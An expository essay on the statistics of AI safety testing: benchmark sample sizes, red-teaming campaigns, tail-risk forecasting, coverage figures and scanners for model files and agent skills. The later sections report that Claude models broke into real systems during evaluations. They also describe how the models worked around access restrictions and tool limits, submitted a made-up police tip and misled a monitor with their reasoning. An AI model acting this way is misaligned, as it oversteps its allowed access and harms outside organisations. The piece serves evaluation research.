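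Two of the eight suites do not measure harmful responses. The 250 prompts Kaur uses from XSTest check whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur includes both because people cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim about releasing a model. The audit therefore examines only what suites of these sizes could show and does not rank their quality.

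### When 520 prompts count for fewer

All of these figures assume that each prompt is an independent trial. Benchmark writers often start from a modest number of templates and reword them, so a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family, which is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if every prompt in a family always gets the same result. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones.

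Using the effective sample size of 153 in the rule of three raises the limit from 0.57 percent to about 2 percent. Kaur says the effective sample size is only an approximation here and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own harm rate. In this example, that model gives a limit of about 1.2 percent, still about twice the original figure.

Several responses to the same prompt also form a cluster. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 described a test with 328 prompts, 4 of which produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the report did not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Users would want to know the rate per response, since they receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate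 it from the report.

In adaptive red teaming, the attacker chooses each prompt after seeing the last response. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. If five campaigns of 100 prompts each find nothing, the limit on the share of campaigns that succeed is 45 percent, whereas counting each prompt as a trial would give a limit of 0.6 percent on the share of prompts that succeed.

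Five campaigns can still be strong evidence if they reliably distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. Getting the same reduction from benchmark prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign also succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable models, a failure divides the odds by only 1.5. Readers therefore need the red team's success rate against acceptable models as well as dangerous ones, and measuring even the rate against dangerous models requires a model known to have the dangerous ability.

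### Test prompts that differ from real use

An upper limit on how often a model responds harmfully to benchmark prompts applies to real use only if real prompts are similar. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chats. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But the collection represents ordinary use, and the benchmarks imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would show how well they do so.

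*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests unreleased models on past ChatGPT conversations. The researchers remove the last response from each conversation and have the unreleased model write a new one. They then compare the rate of harmful responses with the rate they measure after release.

When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent). Predictions based on prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused trouble before were correct in 7 of 13 (54 percent). But across all 20 categories of misbehaviour in the test of GPT-5.4, the simulation's estimates were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

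The simulation's worst estimate was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of this gap to differences between the simulated and real software environments, so realistic prompts are not enough for an accurate estimate if the simulated tools behave differently from the real ones.

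After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They calculated that the audit could detect any kind that occurred in at least 0.00286 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would have given 1 in 233,000. Their threshold is higher because they assumed that auditors need ten examples to notice a new pattern, and they allowed for up to ten patterns. It still depends on auditors never missing a pattern that appears ten times.

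A sample of 700,000 is seven times what Kaur treats as the affordable maximum, so the boundary rate will fall as automated testing becomes cheaper. But halving the rate takes twice as many conversations. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it at all is about 10 percent.

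### Why more prompts don't help with regions nobody sampled

Suppose a third of the online shop's customers write in Spanish, and its agent fails on every Spanish message but never on an English one. A test of a million English prompts with no failures would put an upper bound of 0.0003 percent on the failure rate in English, while the rate across all customers would be 33 percent.

If *u* is the share of real use that the test could never have sampled, the overall rate can be as high as

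*u* + (1 − *u*) × 3/*n*

Increasing *n* shrinks only the second term. Testing even a few prompts from the missing region helps far more. In the shop's case, 300 clean Spanish prompts would reduce the limit for Spanish messages from 100 percent to 1 percent, and the overall limit from 33 percent to about 0.33 percent.

Kaur argues more generally that harm could be concentrated in prompts that the test almost never samples but users send almost all the time. Without some assumption that connects the test prompts to real use, a clean run places no limit on harm in real use.

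Random sampling from real conversations provides that connection for existing uses. Any kind of conversation that makes up more than 3/*n* of the total has at least a 95 percent chance of appearing in a random sample of *n* conversations. Random sampling does not help with new uses, such as those made possible when a developer gives a model new tools.

A test that resembles real use on average can also miss how bad the worst cases get. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that risk scores in testing and in use can be almost identical by two standard measures of difference and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, given enough use.

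### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

The 1/*n* limit applies when each prompt yields only a yes or a no. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt by measuring its *elicitation probability*, the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that gets a refusal almost every time may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000.

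The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *q* of every prompt in the evaluation set.
2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln *q*), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, predicts a nearly straight line for many kinds of data.
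4. Extend the line to the number of prompts that the model will receive in use.

In an invented example, 1 prompt in 100 scores at least −2 (an elicitation probability of 0.06 percent) and 1 in 1,000 scores at least −1.5 (1.1 percent). Each tenfold increase in prompts adds 0.5 to the highest score, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should score about −0.5. This is an elicitation probability of 19 percent, although no prompt in the test came close to it.

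Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from tests of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, which suggests that the forecasts outside that range were far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

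The forecasts assume that the test prompts and the real prompts come from the same source, and that users don't adapt their attacks to the model's responses. The researchers never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, because checking forecasts at a larger scale would have cost too much. For most of the experiments on dangerous substances, they measured the probability of one sentence or keyword, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other ways.

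Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) estimate the probability of any harmful response with fewer samples than direct sampling would need. They alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample responses from the altered version, and weight each response by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples per prompt, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, so most outside auditors of closed models cannot use it.

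A test with one response per prompt can miss harmful behavior that repeated sampling reveals. In one study, Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when researchers took only its single most likely response. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful response. The most harmful of 25 rewordings of one request also raised another model's estimated probability of a harmful response from 0.02 percent to 45 percent.

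Angell and colleagues used their estimates to accurately forecast the worst case among new prompts. But the new set was only about 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, so their result is weak evidence that forecasts for sets a hundred or more times as large would be accurate.

Other researchers are trying to estimate rare failures directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where plain sampling would take too much computing power. One technique breaks a rare event into more common steps. If 1 prompt in 100 reaches a worrying score, and 1 in 100 of those reaches a dangerous one, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces a method for models whose weights are private and tests it on ten open-weight and two frontier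 models. The method searches for prompts that make a model use excessive computing resources. Unlike an ordinary search for bad cases, which can only find such prompts, it also estimates how often the behaviour would occur among a reference set of prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested Jones and colleagues' forecasting method on real chat prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. They measured the probability that each of eleven open-weight models would begin its response with an offensive word. They used 44 test prompts, which made this a harder test than those of Jones and colleagues, who had used at least 100. The forecast was too low for every model. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were not consistently better for larger models.

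One explanation is that the test misses a rare kind of prompt. In an experiment that Schwarzer and Niekum designed to show this, 0.32 percent of prompts were unusually strong attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The line then fits only the ordinary prompts, so extending it gives no information about the attacks.

The forecasts can also be too high. With 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 in deployment, the method on average overestimated the highest value of four scores, including one for offensive first words. An evaluator therefore cannot correct the forecasts by adding a fixed margin. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its worst cases follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the forecast's squared error to about a third and barely changed the model. However, they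 tried it on those prompts only with a model of 0.6 billion parameters.

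## What the word coverage measures

An evaluator who runs all 520 AdvBench prompts and grades every response has covered 100 percent of AdvBench. The same run covers an unknown, and probably tiny, share of the harmful requests people will send to the model after release. These two coverage figures differ in the denominator, the set the evaluator measures the work against.

Four denominators matter in AI audits, and the scan of the online shop's customer-service agent has a different figure for each:

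- Planned checks are the tests that someone decided in advance to run. The contractor reached a judgment on 110 of 200, or 55 percent.
- Items in a searched population can be files, transcripts or conversations. If the agent consists of 40 files and the scanner searched all 40 for exposed passwords, this coverage is 100 percent.
- Named risk categories are the entries on a list of things that could go wrong. Four applied to the agent: instruction overrides, exposed passwords, wrongful refunds and leaks between customers. The scan reached judgments on the first two, or 50 percent.
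- Conditions of real use include languages, tools, the length of a session and the kinds of people who use the system. A third of the shop's customers write in Spanish and every check was in English, so this coverage is at most 67 percent.

A contractor who wanted to look thorough could truthfully report only the 100 percent figure. If the contractor instead completed every remaining applicable check, coverage of checks, files and risk categories would all be 100 percent. Coverage of customers' messages would still be at most 67 percent, because the remaining checks are also in English.

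Coverage can mean the share of planned checks that were completed, which an auditor can raise by planning fewer. It can also mean the share of a population that was examined, but that figure is only as good as the list of items, since a file that nobody listed can't lower it. A risk category may count as covered after one prompt or after ten thousand. The conditions of real use matter most to a buyer, but nobody can list them all, so an auditor can only estimate how many the tests covered.

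Rates of bad behaviour depend on the denominator in the same way. Anthropic searched Claude Mythos 5's training episodes for cases where the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application was simulated. It found them in about 0.025 percent of all training episodes. Most came from a few kinds of computer-use task, where the rate was about 0.65 percent early in training and 0.14 percent late.

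### Code coverage

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines, or of its branching decisions, that run at least once during testing. But a test can run code without checking that it gave the right answer. If the shop's refund function pays out twice the price of an order, a test that calls the function without checking the amount covers every line but misses the error. Code coverage also can't reveal missing code. If the programmer forgot to check that the customer owns the order, the omission doesn't lower the figure because there is no line to count.

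In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) measured how closely code coverage tracks the number of faults a test suite catches. They generated 31,000 test suites for five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. They planted small faults in the programs and counted how many each suite caught. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage, which count decisions and the conditions inside them, predicted fault detection no better than counting lines did.

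The correlation was stronger when they ignored the number of tests, because larger suites both run more code and catch more faults. Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) later argued in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that researchers should not treat size as a confounding variable. The low correlations from 2014 may therefore somewhat understate the link between coverage and fault detection.

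Inozemtseva and Holmes still recommend coverage for finding the under-tested parts of a program. A test cannot catch a fault in a line it never runs, so tests with 40 percent coverage will miss any fault in the other 60 percent of lines. Coverage of 100 percent shows that the tests run every line, but it is otherwise weak evidence that they are any good.

### Where testing is hard, it gets thinner

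Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as routers and firewalls. An accredited laboratory tests a product against a list of requirements, a national body reviews the laboratory's work, and more than thirty countries recognise the resulting certificate. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) describes from the inside how these evaluations go wrong, drawing on public documents and work at an accredited American laboratory between 2019 and 2021.

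Each requirement comes with prescribed tests, and the evaluator runs them all, so coverage is nominally complete. But some requirements get much more testing than others, which Patel attributes to how easy they are to test.

Many devices can play either role in an encrypted connection. When the device is the server, the evaluator's own machine starts the connection, so the evaluator can vary one setting at a time and record everything. When the device is the client, it starts the connection, and the evaluator may have no way to control how. Patel sometimes had to copy the test tools onto the device and run them there. The client role therefore gets less testing, but the certificate shows both roles as passed.

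Other requirements concern what a device does when something breaks, such as refusing to start after a failed self-test. Often nobody can cause that failure from outside, so the vendor supplies a modified build for the test. The evaluator then tests software that differs slightly from what customers will run.

The prescribed tests also check requirements one at a time. A product with 20 settings might need 20 tests, but it has 190 pairs of settings, and a fault may appear only when two particular settings are on together. Patel notes that neither the prescribed tests nor the accompanying vulnerability analysis is designed to find such combinations.

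Patel attributes this mostly to decisions engineers made years earlier, when they designed the product's interfaces, and little of it to laziness or deceit. Those decisions determined how testable the product would be, and testers tested what they could. The shop's contractor did much the same, leaving out the 30 checks that needed a second test account.

An evaluation can also cover every requirement but cover real use poorly. The vendor decides what the laboratory will examine and may leave out the features customers use most. It can also declare that another system, such as a company's staff directory, handles sign-in, in which case the laboratory assumes that this security function works without testing it. The certificate applies only to one version in one configuration. The instructions for reaching that configuration are usually in a separate supplement, and Patel says administrators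 can run a certified product for years without learning that the supplement exists.

By the end, the laboratory knows which requirements it tested heavily and which it barely tested. Its detailed technical report goes to the national body and stays unpublished, and buyers rarely read the documents that are published. Most buyers see only the word "certified", which doesn't show that the testing was uneven.

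Patel's account is good evidence that complete coverage of a list can conceal thin testing. But it describes one evaluator's experience at one laboratory, and it contains no figures for how often any of this happens or how many certificates have the problem.

### A coverage score weighted by consequences

If some tests matter more than others, a coverage figure could count them for more. Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, propose a score of this kind. Before any testing, experts write down who will use the system, under what conditions, what is out of scope and what counts as acceptable behaviour. The range of acceptable behaviour under those conditions is the *operational envelope*. The experts break it down into acceptance criteria, each specific enough to check against a single response, and weight each criterion by how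 bad a failure would be. Coverage is then

(total weight of the criteria with a recorded judgment) / (total weight of all the criteria that apply)

Their example is a chatbot that answers the public's questions during a measles outbreak. It must ask about a person's vaccination status if that is unknown, decline questions about other diseases, and explain how measles spreads when someone asks about public transport. The vaccination criterion gets the most weight because advice that ignores vaccination status could put people in danger.

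Suppose the vaccination criterion has a weight of 5 and the other two have a weight of 1 each. An evaluator who tests only the vaccination criterion covers 5/7 of the total weight, or 71 percent. One who tests only the other two covers 29 percent. Without weights the figures would be 33 and 67 percent, so the evaluator who skipped the most important criterion would score higher.

In the paper's invented results, the evaluation covers 62 percent of the weighted envelope. Of the criteria it covers, the chatbot passes 71 percent and fails 22 percent, and the remaining 7 percent cannot be determined. Hollek and colleagues insist on reporting coverage and results separately, because a merged score could hide that a system had passed every test but faced very few. Multiplying the two figures would not give the share of the envelope that passed, because the 62 percent is weighted and the 71 percent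 is a plain count of criteria.

The score counts a criterion marked "cannot be determined" as covered, so it can be higher than a score that counts only definitive judgments. If all the weights in the measles example were equal, leaving those criteria out would reduce coverage from 62 to about 58 percent.

A criterion also counts as covered after a single judged response, so coverage is the same whether it has one response or 200. At 95 percent confidence, one clean response rules out only failure rates above 95 percent, while 200 independent clean responses rule out rates above 1.5 percent. Hollek and colleagues address this by treating the pass rate of the individual prompts as a sample estimate with its own margin of error, so readers need the number of prompts behind each criterion to judge how thoroughly it was tested.

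Coverage depends most on the envelope. If the evaluator who skipped the vaccination criterion could declare it out of scope, coverage would rise from 29 to 100 percent without another test. Hollek and colleagues therefore say that two scores are comparable only if they share an envelope, and that experts must fix the envelope and the weights before testing starts. With each judgment, an expert also records whether the criteria captured the right things.

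But someone from the organisation that uses or builds the system signs off on the final envelope. In the measles example, that is the company building the chatbot. For formal audits, the method requires the organisation running the evaluation to be separate from the one under test. This protects the judgments better than the denominator, because the organisation under test still signs off on the envelope.

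### Anthropic's transcript reviews

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic published several statements about what Claude had done to real systems during tests. Each came from a different search, so they are not successive answers to one question.

| Statement | What Anthropic searched | How | What it looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet | Search by an AI agent | Internet access from test environments meant to be sealed | Three break-ins, in six runs |
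| 31 August | Recent internal evaluations of unreleased models | Automated monitors | Escapes from the test environment, and misconfigurations | No escapes from Anthropic's own environments; some misconfigurations |
| 9 September | A set of transcripts missing from the July review | A further scan | Break-ins like those in July | One more |
| 9 September | About 481 million transcripts | A filter, then review by Claude of the 9.2 million that it flagged | Cases at least as severe as the four break-ins | No others |
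| 9 October | Runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, by accident or by design; no total given | Transcript review | Less severe unintended actions on real websites and systems | Four kinds; no count |

Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified all three break-ins by the next day. Four of the six runs had attacked the same company. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed anything, so it could not have relied on the victims to report what its search missed.

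Anthropic later explained that it left the search to an AI agent because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. A coverage figure published in July would have been 100 percent, and correct, even though the agent had missed the set of runs that held the fourth break-in.

The August result concerned sandbox escapes, in which a model exploits a flaw to get out of the sealed environment where a test runs. Anthropic found none in evaluations that used its own sandbox tools. The July break-ins had happened in environments built by an outside partner, and the models hadn't needed to escape because someone had left the internet connection open. Finding no escapes from Anthropic's own sandboxes was therefore little reassurance about a repeat of July. The misconfigurations were more relevant. Models had used several of them, though none had led to a break-in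 outside the sandbox.

After the fourth break-in came to light, Anthropic expanded the search more than 3,000-fold, to 481 million transcripts. These came from sources including its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and subagent logs. A filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. Anthropic reported that the search found the four known break-ins again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

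This is much stronger evidence than the July review, but Claude reviewed only about 1 in 52 of the 481 million transcripts. The rest were set aside because they showed no sign of internet access, so the scan might have missed an attack on a machine inside a private network. The scan found all four known break-ins, which suggests it could recognise others like them. But all four came from evaluations built by the same partner, and the written reasoning in one of them had already misled one of Anthropic's other monitors.

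The search also did not establish what Claude had done in tests run by other organisations. In August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5. The September account left that case for a separate assessment. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

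That is about 1 run in 5. The July review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The two rates measure different things, since AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and "unsanctioned actions" is a broader category than break-ins. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat the July figure as a measure of Claude's restraint. Its denominator includes every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it had a reason to try.

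In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a made-up tip through a form on a police department's real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

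None of this contradicts the September statement, which covered only cases of "similar or worse severity", though a reader who remembered it as "no other cases" would have been surprised. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic first searched the wider set of runs for incidents as severe as the break-ins, found none, and only then looked for lesser ones.

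Rijo also points out that Anthropic did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. The October statement shows that these four kinds of behaviour happen, but without those figures outsiders cannot calculate how common they are or how much Anthropic had searched. The review was also unfinished, as Anthropic was still scanning a larger pool of lower-risk transcripts, its own everyday use of Claude, and training environments with internet access.

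All of these searches looked through existing transcripts, and an untested situation leaves no transcript. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits "did not adequately model the conditions" of the break-ins. Those runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic is now adding tests that run for thousands of turns, tasks that are impossible as written, and settings with several agents.

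### Estimating the kinds of failure nobody has seen

The failures a test finds can suggest how many it has missed. If a red team keeps running into the same few failures, it has probably seen most of what its method can find. If almost every failure is new, there are probably many more.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a way to measure this while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. Let *n* be the number of tests and *f*₁ the number of kinds of result that turned up exactly once. The probability that the next test will produce a kind not seen before is approximately

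*f*₁/*n*

Of the *n* tests, *f*₁ produced a kind of result that no other test produced. Each of these would have surprised someone who had seen all the other tests. The next test should therefore produce a new kind of result about *f*₁/*n* of the time.

Suppose a red team replays 1,000 customer conversations with the shop's agent, chosen at random from real ones, and 30 of them go wrong.

| Times a kind of failure turned up | Number of kinds | Conversations |
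|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |

Six kinds of failure turned up exactly once, so the estimate is 6/1,000, or 0.6 percent. If the shop fixes all eleven known kinds without causing new ones, it should expect the failure rate to fall from 3 percent to about 0.6 percent, with the remaining failures being of kinds nobody has seen. The estimate is rough because it is based on only six single sightings, and another 1,000 conversations could easily have produced three or ten.

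In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao published a related formula that estimates the number of unseen kinds. It divides the square of *f*₁ by twice the number of kinds seen exactly twice. Here that is 36/6, so at least about six kinds of failure are probably still missing. Neither formula measures how serious they are.

Marcel Böhme brought these methods to software testing in *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018). The paper focuses on fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Böhme treats the tool like an ecologist surveying a forest. Each input is a sample, and the species might be the different paths that inputs take through the program. If new inputs are still revealing new paths at a high rate, the tester has a reason to continue even if nothing has crashed.

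An AI evaluator with a clean run could do something similar by sorting all of the model's responses into kinds, including the harmless ones. Suppose 26 kinds of response appear exactly once each in 520 clean responses. About 5 percent of further responses would then be of a new kind. The rule of three still gives a tighter limit on the rate of harmful responses, about 0.6 percent, but the 5 percent estimate shows that the test has not yet covered a good deal of the model's behaviour.

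Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to language models in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. They estimate how much a model knows but has not yet shown, based on how often each item of knowledge appears in its answers. Red teaming is a harder case because the Good–Turing estimate requires tests drawn independently from one unchanging source, and a good attacker learns from each attempt. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call the resulting error "adaptive bias" and study it in fuzzing tools that build on their earlier discoveries.

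Repeating a test to confirm a failure is sensible, but the repeats have to be left out of the count because they can ruin the estimate. If the shop's red team repeats every failure twice and logs the repeats as new tests, no kind of failure will have turned up exactly once. The estimate will then drop from 0.6 percent to zero, although the team has learned nothing about other failures.

The estimate also depends on graders noticing a failure the first time it appears. Williams and colleagues assumed that OpenAI's auditors would need ten examples to notice a new pattern. Such auditors would miss the failures that appear only once, which the formula counts.

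In Anthropic's July review, the estimate depends on what counts as a kind. If each of the three break-ins is its own kind, one kind appeared in four runs and the other two appeared in one run each, so the estimate is 2/141,006, or about 1 run in 70,000. If all three are examples of one kind, a model attacking real systems through a connection that should have been closed, then no kind appeared exactly once and the estimate is zero. The runs were also not independent, since many repeated the same exercise. Both estimates apply only to further runs from the same pool, and the fourth break-in was in transcripts that Anthropic had left out of that pool.

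## How security scanners report what they could not inspect

Security scanners examine model files and agent skills one at a time, so researchers can count how often a scanner fails to reach a judgment. Rule-based scanners search each file for patterns their developers have listed, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it. Others ask a language model whether the file or skill looks malicious. Hybrid scanners do both.

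Many developers save models in Pickle, a Python format whose files can run code as they load, so a scanner has to read them without loading them. In an agent skill, the danger may also be in plain English, because an agent follows the instructions in the skill's SKILL.md file. Rules written for code often miss harmful instructions in English.

Any of these scans can leave some content uninspected. The scanner may not support the file's format, may fail to parse a damaged file, or may run out of time. Many scanners also skip files above a certain size, and a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Cisco's *Scan Policies*, from the manual for its free Skill Scanner, explains how users can limit the number of files, the size of each file and the depth of nesting. One sample configuration sets the file size limit at 2 MB. Such limits keep scans fast but leave some content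 unscanned.

### A perfect score on half the files

Researchers at eBay measured how often three free scanners for model files stop short. For *Beyond F1*, they built 170 test files in Pickle and the related PyTorch format, and grouped them into 145 families so that renamed copies of a file would count only once. Seventy families were malicious and 65 were benign. The other ten consisted of deliberately damaged files, which the researchers left unlabelled. They ran every scanner on every file and sorted the results into six outcomes:

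- Detected: the scan finished and reported a relevant threat.
- Clean: the scan finished and reported no relevant threat.
- Not applicable: the scanner does not cover this format.
- Scan incomplete: the scanner reached no definitive judgment.
- Scanner error: the scanner failed to run, or its output was unreadable.
- Non-security finding: the scanner reported something else, such as a structural fault.

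The table shows the results for the 135 labelled families.

| Scanner | Families judged | Malicious, detected | Malicious, no judgment | Benign, cleared | Benign, flagged | Benign, no judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 67 | 22 | 48 | 45 | 0 | 20 |
| ModelAudit | 135 | 70 | 0 | 5 | 60 | 0 |
| Fickling | 110 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 15 |

ModelScan scored 100 percent on the 67 families it judged, in precision (the share of its alarms that were correct), recall (another name for sensitivity) and F1, a kind of average of the two that researchers often use to rank scanners. These scores exclude the families it did not judge. It caught only 22 of all 70 malicious families, or 31 percent.

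ModelScan judged 49.6 percent of all labelled families and made no mistakes on them, so multiplying coverage by sensitivity would predict that it caught about half of the malicious families. It caught only 31 percent, because it finished scanning 31 percent of the malicious families and 69 percent of the benign ones. Timeouts cannot explain most of the unfinished scans, since the researchers allowed ModelScan 60 seconds per file and 95 percent of its runs took less than about 16 seconds.

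ModelAudit gave a verdict on every family and flagged all the malicious ones, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 benign ones. Fickling flagged all 110 labelled families on which it gave a verdict, so its alarms did not separate malicious files from harmless ones in this test. Both tools flagged all 48 malicious families that ModelScan left unfinished. ModelAudit also flagged all 20 benign families in that group, so its alarms did not separate malicious from benign there either.

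The researchers counted an alarm as false if the file did nothing malicious. The benign files contained constructs that can run code, though the code in them was harmless, so a company that bans all files capable of running code would have wanted most of those alarms.

A single score cannot describe both false alarms and unfinished scans. Counting ModelScan's unfinished families as misses would lower its F1 score from 100 to 48 percent, but the lower score would also be misleading, because ModelScan never reported those files as clean. The two problems also need different remedies. ModelScan's users need another way to check 68 labelled families. ModelAudit raised 130 alarms, 60 of them false, so its users need someone to sort through them. A report should therefore give both the accuracy of a scanner's judgments and the share of files it judged.

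The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The researchers made all the files and chose the mix to expose differences between scanners, so a collection of real files could produce far more or far fewer unfinished scans. The test also covered only one version of each scanner and two related formats. None of the three scanners can rule out a backdoor trained into a model's weights, even if it finishes scanning every file.

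### Instructions that the language model never received

A scan of an agent skill can appear to finish even though part of the package went unread. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. They ran the detectors that need a language model with each of three models, then read the detectors' reports and logs to find out why each missed malicious skill got through. The best detector overall, skill-vetter, missed 7 percent of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3 percent of the benign ones when it ran on Qwen3.6.

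Cisco's Skill Scanner can combine rules with a language model. It puts a skill's contents into a single prompt for the model and leaves out anything that exceeds its limits. Yang and colleagues counted 200 scans across the three models in which this mode missed a malicious skill, so the same skill can be counted up to three times. In 66 of those scans, neither the rules nor the model detected the harmful content. In 39 of the 66, the scanner had left the main instructions out of the prompt because they were too long, but the skill still passed.

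Unread text did not cause most of the other misses. In 119 of the 200 cases, Skill Scanner detected the malicious behaviour but graded it too low to block the skill. AI-Infra-Guard, a detector from the Chinese company Tencent that uses a language model as an agent, found the problem and later dismissed it in 324 of its 412 misses. It classified some findings as out of scope and others as harmless. In 29 cases, an early finding was missing from the final report, with no explanation. Similarly, skill-vetter dismissed a correct finding in 151 of its 177 misses. In 19 of those, it advised users to install the skill after fixing the problem, which left the unfixed skill available.

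Grading everything more severely would not solve this. One rule for undeclared network access matched 48.3 percent of malicious skills, but blocking every match would also reject 29.3 percent of benign ones. Yang and colleagues had more success with new instructions that told skill-vetter not to dismiss an attack it had already identified merely because, for example, the package contained no code. Together with other instructions meant to reduce false alarms, these improved the average F1 score in eight of nine tests. In the exception, a test with Qwen3.6, the detector missed about 114 of 154 malicious skills, up from 109.

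Failed scans can also disappear from the statistics. Yang and colleagues excluded runtime errors, such as timeouts, from their accuracy figures and listed them in a separate column. The rule-based detector skillscan-security had 53 errors, and the counts in the paper show that all 53 were on malicious skills. Its published recall of 85 percent covers only completed scans, and falls to 80 percent when the failed scans are counted as misses.

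Some detectors made the opposite mistake and treated an incomplete inspection as a sign of malice. Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings that had contributed to false alarms, and 175 of them (6 percent) were essentially reports that the detector could not examine the skill properly. The agent running skill-vetter treated missing or inaccessible code as suspicious. One Skill Scanner rule rates insufficient analysis as a high-severity problem, which is enough to reject a skill, so the scanner rejected some benign skills because it could not read enough of them. It also passed some malicious skills whose main instructions its language model had not read.

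According to Cisco's *FAQ*, Skill Scanner gives each package an "analyzability score", which falls when the package contains binary files that the scanner cannot interpret. Users can choose the score at which the scanner issues a warning. The score is useful, but turning it into a severity grade puts unreadable files on the same scale as code that steals passwords. Yang and colleagues recommend treating gaps in inspection as uncertainty.

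Even a finished scan may give different results when repeated if it relies on a language model. When Yang and colleagues ran AI-Infra-Guard three times on the same set of real skills from public registries, its verdict changed for 64 percent of them. Its average accuracy varied much less between runs, so a user could not tell from an accuracy table that running the scan again might change the result.

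### A result for almost every skill

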